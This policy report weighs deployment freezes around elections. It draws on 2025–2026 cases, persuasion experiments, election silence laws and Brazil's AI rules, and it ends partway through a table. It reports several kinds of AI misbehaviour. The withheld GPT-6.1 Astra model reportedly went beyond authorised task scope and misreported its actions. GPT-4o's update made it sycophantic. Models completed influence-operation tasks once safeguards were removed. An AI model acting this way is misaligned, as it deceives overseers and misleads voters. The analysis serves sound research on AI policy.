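# Should AI developers freeze deployments before elections, market events and emergencies?

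## What a deployment freeze would stop, and what AI developers do now

A deployment freeze is a period, with a stated start and end, in which an AI developer ships no new models, features or behaviour changes to its users, apart from listed exceptions. This report considers freezes for elections, scheduled market announcements and emergencies. Supporters worry that a faulty change may do harm just before an outcome that nobody can redo. Critics answer that a freeze delays repairs as well as mistakes. Similar pauses exist outside AI. Many companies halt changes to their software in busy seasons, and some countries ban campaigning in the last hours before a vote.

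Deployment means making a new or changed AI system available to users. It includes launching a new model and editing an existing system's instructions, filters, tools or features. These edits matter because much of what shapes a chatbot's answer about, say, a voter registration deadline can change while the model stays the same.

### The parts that can change

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude has several layers, and engineers can usually change one without changing the others. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates based on ordinary software practice, and they differ between companies.

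| Layer | What it does | Time to change | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that produce the answers | Days for a light retraining, months for a new model | Minutes to hours, while the old weights remain on the servers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Minutes | Minutes |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that block or alter risky requests and answers | Minutes for a rule or threshold, days or weeks for a newly trained filter | Minutes |
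| Search and data sources | Web search and outside databases that feed the answers | Weeks to build a connection, minutes to switch it on | Minutes |
| Routing | The rule that sends each question to one of several models | Minutes | Minutes |
| Product features | Banners, image tools, memory, buttons | Days to months to build, minutes to switch on | Minutes on a website, days in a phone app that users must update |

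The last column covers only the rollback, or return to the previous version. Somebody must notice the fault first, and a rollback does not help people who have already read a wrong answer and logged off. It also brings back any faults the old version had.

System prompts and routing deserve as much attention as the models themselves, because a freeze on new models alone would still let developers change both. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company's system prompts include explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. A careless edit to that text could affect all of those conversations within minutes, with no launch and perhaps no announcement. Routing can change just as quickly. A developer short of computing power might send more questions to a smaller model, and users would get weaker answers under the same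 product name.

Even a strict freeze would not keep a chatbot's answers constant through a campaign, because its data sources would keep changing. ChatGPT takes US voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local officials and tracks changes through the election period, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). When a county moves a polling place, ChatGPT's answer should change too, even though OpenAI has not released anything. A freeze can stop changes to how a chatbot connects to the database or to web search, but nobody would want it to stop updates to the information they provide.

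### Which events suit a freeze

Before setting a freeze around an event, a developer needs to know whether the date is predictable and whether the outcome can be redone.

A national election is the clearest case. US law puts federal elections on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so a developer can plan for one years ahead. A voter who misses a deadline because of an AI model's wrong answer loses that vote. Courts occasionally annul an election, as Romania's did in December 2024, but the rerun comes months later and is a new contest with new campaigns. One difficulty is that an election lasts longer than a day, since many Americans vote early or by post and counting continues after election day. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI would keep its election monitoring centre open until officials had counted all the votes.

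A central bank's interest-rate decision also has a published date. A bad outcome is easier to repair, because the bank can change course at a later meeting and prices can recover from a false report within minutes. But an investor who sold on bad information usually cannot cancel the trade. If a freeze makes sense here at all, it should probably last only hours.

Nobody can predict the date of an earthquake, so any rule would have to start a freeze after one strikes. By then people need current information about roads, shelters and aftershocks, and a freeze could keep a wrong answer in place. The harm from a wrong answer could be as grave as in any election, because an earthquake's worst consequences are permanent.

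### What developers published for the 2026 midterms

Preparations for the US midterm congressional elections of 3 November 2026 show what AI developers do without a freeze. In March, Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies recommending measures against deceptive election content. By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for the midterms, and Google had updated its elections page. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares the three companies' approaches and briefly covers others, including Meta and xAI.

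OpenAI and Anthropic both used Democracy Works for voting information. OpenAI put the organization's data inside ChatGPT's answers and added live vote counts from the Associated Press, while Anthropic displayed a banner on Claude.ai that sent users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. Anthropic also tested whether Claude would search the web, using more than 200 questions about the midterms, each worded three ways. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time, though this is weaker evidence than a test of whether they answered correctly. Google's page stressed direct links to official resources. Bernard found that Google's default search still left AI content out of election results, while the Gemini chatbot responded to election questions. The day before the vote, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.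 Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

The misuse rules overlap a good deal. OpenAI prohibited election interference, political advertising on its platform, and the mass production of campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic prohibited deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to sway politics, voter fraud and misleading claims about voting, and it published test results:

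- On 600 single requests, half harmful and half legitimate, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 99.8%.
- In longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations, the figures fell to 94% and 90%.
- When Anthropic tested whether models could run such an operation on their own, its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place. With the safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks.

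The last result matters for late changes because the capability was already in the model's weights, and the protection depended partly on safeguards that a developer can alter or break.

Meta's election statement covered labels for AI-generated advertising and work against influence campaigns, but Bernard found nothing in it about safeguards for the company's chatbot, Meta AI, or its Llama models. He found no clear elections policy at xAI, and cited a San Francisco Standard report that xAI's chatbot would endorse candidates.

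Before each model launch, Anthropic tests for political bias by comparing how fully and fairly Claude handles prompts from across the political spectrum. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Those scores are from April and cover the models available then. OpenAI cited a bias evaluation it had announced the previous autumn, and Google's elections page did not discuss political bias. Unlike testing alone, a freeze would mean that the version people consult in the last weeks before an election has published results, provided the developer tested it before the freeze began.

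OpenAI and Google both mark the output of their image generators with SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed. Anthropic offers no image generator. OpenAI also began responding to requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, with cartoon-like illustrations. Outside tests raised doubts about such limits across the industry. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes work by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Its study from February to August found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Follow-up tests in October still found significant flaws in the safeguards. Ahmed advised companies to act quickly in the remaining days, which is close to the opposite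 of freezing deployments.

OpenAI's plan does not include a deployment freeze, and neither does Anthropic's April plan, in which the company promised to keep adjusting its safeguards throughout the election cycle. Bernard's comparison lists no freeze for Google, Meta or xAI. Meta's separate window for political advertising restricts advertisers but leaves Meta free to change its own AI products.

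On 20 October, two weeks before polling day, OpenAI announced that the Democracy Works connection was live across languages and that ChatGPT now applied the cartoon treatment. The Associated Press counts were to appear only after polls closed, so part of the product would start working on election night. Engineers can ship a feature like that weeks early and leave it inactive until a set hour, so a freeze rule would have to specify whether it covers shipping a feature or activating it. These changes were all meant to help voters, but a strict freeze from 1 October would have blocked any that OpenAI had not finished by then.

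OpenAI also set up an Election Operations Center, which brought staff together to respond quickly to problems and enforce the company's rules. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, described its purpose as preventing rogue behaviour by the models and use that broke OpenAI's terms. Staff could still ban an abusive account during a freeze, but repairing a filter or a wrong answer requires a deployment, so the centre would need an exception.

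### A date or a condition

Developers held back models in the autumn of 2026 because of safety concerns, not because of the date. In September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on safety grounds (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within the authorised scope of a task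 and of reporting the actions it had taken.

This was a condition-based delay, which lasts until a system passes a safety or security test. A calendar-based freeze starts and ends with an outside event, regardless of the quality of the change. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed its tests on 1 November, two days before the vote, OpenAI could have released it that day under a condition-based delay but would have had to wait under a calendar-based freeze. If the model had still been failing on 4 November, an election freeze that ended with polling day would no longer have stopped its release.

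The two rules guard against different failures, and a developer could adopt both. A condition-based delay stops only the faults that tests catch. A calendar-based freeze also keeps out new faults that tests would miss, but it holds back sound changes too. OpenAI's original schedule suggests that the election calendar had little influence on its release plans in 2026. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, the last full month of the campaign, after releasing three other models in September.

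Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training, though it could be mistaken for a deployment freeze. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that asked for legislation to pace AI development and described the company's own steps. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the central passage. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Users would notice nothing at first, because the delay withholds no finished product.

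Some coverage confused this with a separate decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. But the article quotes Amodei describing a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The quoted remarks don't specify how long that pause would last. Of the two decisions, only the pause in releases halts deployment, and it too depends on a condition. Even the January date for training was provisional, since Amodei said that Anthropic might wait longer if its progress on safety and security fell short.

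Two major models did appear within about two weeks of the vote. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. An unannounced election freeze would produce this timing, but so could ordinary schedules or safety work that happened to finish in November, so the dates alone are no evidence that either company waited for the election. Neither company's election plan gives the vote as a reason for the timing of model launches, and the Associated Press and CyberScoop reports on the autumn's delays give only safety and security reasons.

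## What a late change to an AI system can do to voters

A change to a chatbot can harm voters only if several things happen in sequence. A fault gets past the developer's tests, and many users start getting worse answers at the same time. The developer takes hours or days to notice the fault and reverse it. Meanwhile, some of those users vote or decide not to, and a correction may never reach them. Several incidents in 2025 illustrate the early steps. Evidence that chatbots can influence voters comes mostly from experiments, and surveys roughly estimate how many people ask chatbots about elections.

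### The ChatGPT update before Canada's election

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributes the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

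The fault came from post-training, in which a developer adjusts an already trained model using example answers and reward signals (scores that make some kinds of answer more likely). OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

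The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

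Besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. Neither account discusses elections, but the model could easily have agreed with a user who suspected that the vote was rigged or saw no point in voting. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Canada held its federal election on Monday 28 April, the day OpenAI began the rollback.

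| Date in 2025 | ChatGPT | Canada's election |
|---|---|---|
| 18–21 April | Previous version in use | More than seven million people vote early |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update | Campaign continues |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release | Campaign continues |
| Sunday 27 April | The fault is clear to OpenAI, which edits the system prompt late at night | Last day before the vote |
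| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version | Polling day |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the previous version back, and paying users are due to follow | Day after the vote |

Early voters cast their ballots before the update, but people who voted on the Monday could have been using the faulty version for up to four days. The edit to the system prompt softened its behaviour only hours before the first polls opened, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025). So some Canadians may have consulted the faulty model on polling day. Nobody has shown that it affected the vote, and OpenAI's accounts give no figures for Canada.

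A condition-based delay would not have helped, because the update met OpenAI's conditions. A calendar-based freeze beginning a week before the election would have kept it away from Canadian voters. A better test might also have done so, without holding back other changes. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a release. Both of its repairs were also deployments, so a freeze without exceptions would have blocked them if the fault had arrived just before the freeze began.

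OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so a Canadian election official had little reason to check ChatGPT's answers that weekend. Neither account mentions contacting people who had received faulty answers. A developer that stores conversations could search for the affected ones and show those users a correction, but it would come too late for anyone who had already voted.

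### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. Three times in 2025, changes to its instructions altered what it told users about political subjects.

On 23 February, the day Germany elected a new parliament, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation could see in part of its reasoning an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without approval and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out. Nobody has shown that the change was connected to the election or affected it.

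On 14 May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

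In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions to the bot, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. According to xAI, the update had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, which led it to repeat extremist views. The code was live for 16 hours.

A freeze on new models would have prevented none of these incidents. A freeze that also covered system prompts and surrounding code would have stopped the July update, which was a routine change with an unexpected result. It might not have stopped the February and May changes. If xAI's explanations are right, employees bypassed the normal approval process to make them, and somebody who ignores a review rule may ignore a freeze too. The company needs a technical lock on the prompt to prevent such changes. The wrong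 ballot deadlines that Grok gave in 2024 were a different problem, a known error that needed a fix.

People noticed Grok's faults quickly because its replies on X are public and thousands of people can compare them. Most conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are private, so a user who gets an odd answer about a candidate can't tell whether other users are getting it too.

### Smaller changes during the 2024 US campaign

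Those incidents made the news because the answers were so strange. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) looked for less obvious changes. They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models between 23 July and 12 November 2024, most of them every day. They started with 573 basic questions and asked each one on its own and with each of 21 additions, such as "I am a Democrat". Eight of the models had no internet access. A model from the search company Perplexity had its own web access, and the researchers connected the other three to Google Search.

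In such a study, it is difficult to tell whether the model or the world has changed. If a chatbot describes Kamala Harris differently in September than in August, its developer may have altered it, or Harris may have done something new. Cen and colleagues therefore wrote 158 questions whose answers should not depend on the date, such as one about a candidate's voting record before 2024 and another about the debate over healthcare before that year. If those answers shift, the likely cause is a change to the system. The other 415 questions covered things that campaign news could affect, such as recent controversies. The team also asked 32 questions about mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. A shift in those answers would suggest a general update, while a shift confined to political questions might come from new election safeguards.

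To compare so many free-text answers, the researchers used software that converts each answer into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They then measured how far each day's answer, *u*, lay from the average answer to the same question over the whole period, *v*:

distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

This is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles, meaning they have nothing in common. If a developer makes a lasting change to a model, the distance jumps to a new level and stays there.

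The models without internet access had jumps on three dates. The jump on 2 October affected only GPT-4o and was caused by a version change. The researchers had been using whichever version OpenAI supplied under that name, and between 2 and 3 October OpenAI switched from a version dated May to one dated August. A programmer who relied on "gpt-4o" would have received a different model a month before the election without changing any code.

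On 3 September the answers of several Claude and GPT models shifted, while those of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The shift was prominent in answers to election-prediction and exit-poll questions, but not in answers about the election process. Cen and colleagues found no clear cause. It would be odd for two rival companies to change their systems on the same day, so the explanation may lie in the study's own set-up. The researchers' queries to Perplexity also moved to a different model version around that date. On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions that news could affect jumped too. That jump is also unexplained, and it is puzzling because the team had requested the same dated version of the model throughout.

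The differences in wording were small. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted exit-poll opinions of Harris and mentioned a "net unfavorable rating". The next day, it instead referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". When answering a question about income and voting, it also began to add that poorer voters may lean Democratic. No single user would have noticed much, but a change like this by a developer reaches everyone who asks.

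Cen and colleagues also mention gradual drifts in their introduction, but in their detailed results they describe irregular day-to-day variation, which was greater for Gemini 1.0 Pro than for Claude 3 Haiku. This variation occurred even though the researchers had turned off randomness in the models' word choice. They could not identify its source, so a freeze might not remove it.

The study has one large limitation as evidence about voters. The researchers queried the models through the interface that programmers use, but most people use chatbots, which add system prompts and filters and so have more parts that a developer can alter. Some of the apparent changes also have mundane explanations. A jump in the search-connected GPT-4o around 11 October may simply reflect a rise in incomplete answers, because the researchers cut off responses after about 100 words to save money.

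### How far a chatbot can shift opinion

Two sets of large experiments on political persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*.

In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election, according to the journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025). Participants stated how likely they were to vote for Trump or Harris, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to argue politely and factually for one of the two. The political scientists Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average shift at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Science in Poland reported that chatbots arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and those arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. About a third of the effect remained a month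 later.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and found shifts of about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures use different scales, so they are only roughly comparable.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from UK adults for their *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Under average conditions, the chatbots shifted opinion by 9.4 points. With the most persuasive combination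 of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Their main interest was in what makes a model persuasive, and this bears directly on late changes.

| Change | Added effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training | 3.50 |
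| Software that picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies, added to open models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.43 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%. A developer can change both without building a new model. Model size, which gets most of the attention at a launch, mattered less.

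The result for GPT-4o is the closest to a real late update. The researchers compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions, which OpenAI had released under the same name. When told to persuade, the newer version moved opinion by 3.50 points more than the older one, and the share of its factual claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. More persuasive set-ups were often less accurate. They made more claims, and the number of claims did more to persuade people than their accuracy did. An ordinary update can therefore change both a model's influence and its reliability while its users see the same product.

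Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If most of an effect fades within a month, a fault in the last week before a vote does more damage than the same fault in the summer. This is a reason to place any freeze close to the election. But a late fault can also influence fewer people, since many have already voted or made up their minds.

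A newer experiment measured actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions and charities. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the conversations took about seven minutes. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first study, participants urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than people who chatted about a neutral subject. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

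The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Telling a model to use facts worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

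A developer that tests whether an update shifts political opinions could therefore miss an effect on what people do. In an election, a sycophantic model would probably convert few people, since it agrees with whatever they already think, but it might encourage committed supporters to act on their views or discouraged ones to stay at home. Nobody has tested this with an update like the one of April 2025, and signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

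### Why real effects may be smaller

In all of these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to persuade. A normal update contains no such instruction. According to its election plan, Anthropic's system prompts call for political neutrality, so a fault would have to overcome that instruction before it produced anything like the experimental effects. The experiments are better evidence of what a malicious or badly mistaken instruction could do than of what a typical bug would do.

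Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and those in the petition study were paid to talk to it. Real voters can end the conversation, and they hear from friends, news outlets and the other side. Vargiu and Nai think it is unclear how the effects would carry over to real politics. But David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, told Scientific American that the findings go against the common view that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics.

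People may also discount a chatbot that they think is taking sides. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in three-round conversations where ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. If the same holds for elections, an obvious fault such as Grok's in May 2025 would do less to change minds than a slight bias that nobody noticed.

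Getting voters to talk to a chatbot is another obstacle. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used two survey experiments and a simulation to estimate what a campaign would spend to persuade one voter. Including the cost of reaching people, the estimate was $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The paper still concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because campaigns would struggle to expose enough voters to them. It predicted that the risk would grow as more people used chatbots.

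This last objection applies strongly to a campaign that builds its own persuasive bot, but less to a faulty update to ChatGPT or Claude. The campaign has to find an audience, which the developer already has. People who ask ChatGPT or Claude about the election have chosen to do so, and may trust the answer more than they would trust an advertisement. How much a late fault could affect voters then depends on how many people ask.

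### How many voters ask

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*; *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The figure was 11% for adults under 50 and 4% for older ones. Among the 427 respondents who used chatbots this way, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere. Some 40% wanted suggestions about how to decide whom to vote for, and the same share asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. Each of these two groups is about 3% of all adults.

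Other surveys also suggest that only a minority of people use chatbots for political information. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), based on an April 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics and 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, described in caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. That is higher than Pew's 8%, but the poll measured intentions and covered only registered voters.

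*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics made up 3–4% of conversations in two large collections of chats, and that most political use involved getting help with a task rather than airing an opinion. Some people do ask for a recommendation and get one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal voter who asked Claude how to help stop a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another Democrat, Nithya Raman. This was not obviously a fault, since she had asked for strategic advice, but a small change in how Claude weighs two candidates could change the advice such a voter gets.

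Pew's figures can be used to estimate how many people a factual error might reach. The United States has about 270 million adults, so roughly 8.6 million of them used chatbots for questions about registration, polling places or postal voting. If each asked once during the last four weeks of the campaign, half used the same chatbot, and a fault in it lasted four days, about 600,000 people would have asked that chatbot during the fault. If the fault made one answer in 20 wrong, about 30,000 people would have received wrong information. That is an average of about 70 people in each of the 435 House of Representatives districts, and some of them would have checked elsewhere or already known the right answer.

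The total is less reassuring if the error is concentrated in one place. On the same assumptions, a fault that always gives the wrong deadline for one state, with 3% of the country's adults, would mislead about 18,000 people. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by fewer than 12,000 votes. To change a result like that, though, the error would have to stop a large share of those people from voting and affect one side's supporters much more than the other's. A wrong deadline would usually lose both sides votes, so it could keep thousands of people from voting without changing the winner.

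## Election silence, broadcast limits and late changes to voting rules

Many democracies restrict what people may do just before a vote. Limits on campaigning give candidates time to answer late accusations and voters time to think. Other limits stop legislators, officials and judges from changing the voting rules at the last moment.

The limits on officials are the closer parallel to a deployment freeze. A developer that updates a chatbot in the last week of a campaign is usually acting more like an election office that moves a polling place or edits the voter roll than like a campaigner, because it is changing a service that voters rely on. But speech limits are also useful to study when designing a freeze, because countries have tried them in many forms.

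### Who has to stay silent

The rules vary considerably between countries. The four examples below come from India's Representation of the People Act, France's Electoral Code, the Broadcasting Code of the UK regulator Ofcom, and South Korea's Public Official Election Act.

| Country | Who and what the rule covers | Length | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Anyone: election meetings, processions, and election material on television or similar media, in the area about to vote | 48 hours, ending when voting closes | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
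| France | Anyone: leaflets, electronic campaign messages to the public, election meetings | From the start of the day before the vote until polls close | A fine of €3,750 |
| United Kingdom | Broadcasters: discussion of election issues, and results of opinion polls | Polling day, while polling stations are open | A fine or, for licensed broadcasters, loss of the licence |
| South Korea | Anyone: realistic AI-made images, audio or video used for campaigning | 90 days before the election, and election day | Seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won |

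India held its 2024 national election in seven rounds over six weeks, so television could broadcast a rally in one state to voters in another that was observing silence. The Act also predates the internet. In 2019, social media companies partly filled that gap with a voluntary code, agreeing to act within three hours when the Election Commission reports a violation during the 48-hour silence period.

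The French code also bars candidates from raising a new point of controversy so late that opponents cannot usefully reply before the campaign ends. This rule resembles a freeze because it restricts only what is new. It could not stop hackers from posting emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign online on the Friday evening before the Sunday runoff in 2017. Macron's team issued a statement just before silence began at midnight, and the commission overseeing the campaign asked news outlets not to publish the emails' contents. The silence probably helped Macron by limiting coverage, but he won about two-thirds of the vote and the leak was unlikely to change the result.

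Ofcom's rules don't stop newspapers, websites and chatbots from discussing the election throughout polling day. A British voter who hears no political debate on the radio that day can still ask ChatGPT to compare the parties.

South Korea's 90-day ban is much longer than the others. The country's election commission reported 129 violations in the ban's first 19 days, before the parliamentary election of April 2024. But a ban that long only works if the election date is known well in advance. When the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol on 4 April 2025, the country had to elect a successor within 60 days, which was too soon for a full 90-day ban. A developer with a long freeze would have the same problem in any country that can call a snap election.

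### Brazil's 72-hour window

Brazil held its October 2026 general election under one of the most detailed sets of AI rules written for any election. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections and settles disputes about them. On 2 March, its judges unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which changed the campaign rules in two ways that matter here.

Under the first change, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours afterwards. The ban applies even to content that carries the AI label required at other times. Platforms must remove banned content immediately, with or without a court order. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, wrote that the aim was to keep unwanted surprises out of the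 most critical period. His colleague Dias Toffoli called the period "technological silence" at a seminar in July, according to a bulletin from the TSE (2026).

The court had used a similar window in 2022. Ten days before that year's runoff, it banned online campaign advertising from 48 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it. It had found that blogs and websites were taking money for political posts (Peduzzi, 2022).

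The 2026 ban covers new content, so a labelled AI video that a campaign posted four days before the vote could apparently stay online. The text mentions only candidates and public figures, although the Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* called the ban a total blackout on synthetic content. Bortolon (2026), in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*, described AI videos in which invented voters, who are neither candidates nor public figures, announced their choice for president. The videos had 7.4 million views on TikTok by late August.

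In September, the court ruled 5–2 that a deepfake in political advertising includes realistic synthetic content showing any "living, deceased or fictional person", AP (2026) reported. In the same case, it voted 4–3 not to punish the opposition candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, whose party convention had featured an AI-generated video of his imprisoned father endorsing him. The majority reasoned that the video was for a private event before his candidacy was official. Campaigns therefore learned what counted as a deepfake only about a month before the first round.

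Experts also pointed to gaps in enforcement. Fernando Neisser, an electoral lawyer, told the Rio Times that the rules put the burden on social media platforms and required little of the companies whose tools make the content. He asked how Instagram could be expected to detect fakes that users, courts and the federal police struggle to recognise. The status of material shared on WhatsApp and Telegram was unclear.

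### Brazil's ban on chatbot recommendations

The second change applied directly to AI companies and had no 72-hour limit. The companies may not let their systems rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even when a user asks. The change also forbids opinions about candidates and any direct or indirect favouritism.

The resolution set no specific penalty for breaking this rule. Neisser said in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that a court resolution can fill in the details of election law but cannot create a new penalty or offence. Another lawyer told AFP that a judge might still impose a daily fine, but that the company could challenge the amount. Neisser also said that the court had built up working arrangements with social media platforms since 2018 but had none yet with OpenAI.

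Some weeks after the rule took effect, AFP asked chatbots who the best candidates would be. *Chatbots at the ballot box* (AFP, April 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all still ranked politicians. ChatGPT described Tarcisio de Freitas and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options, although Freitas had already ruled out running. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth, and Flávio Bolsonaro ranked last or did not appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, and Google said that Gemini's answers do not necessarily reflect the company's views.

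The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro ran a more systematic test than AFP's informal one. Its study, *Boca de IA* (2026), compared seven chatbots in March and May, before and after the rule. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for every question, so that earlier chats could not influence the answers. They asked who the candidates were, whom to vote for, who would be best on crime, health or the economy, who would make the best governor of each of five states, and whether Brazil's voting machines were reliable.

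| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | Answers that ranked candidates, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
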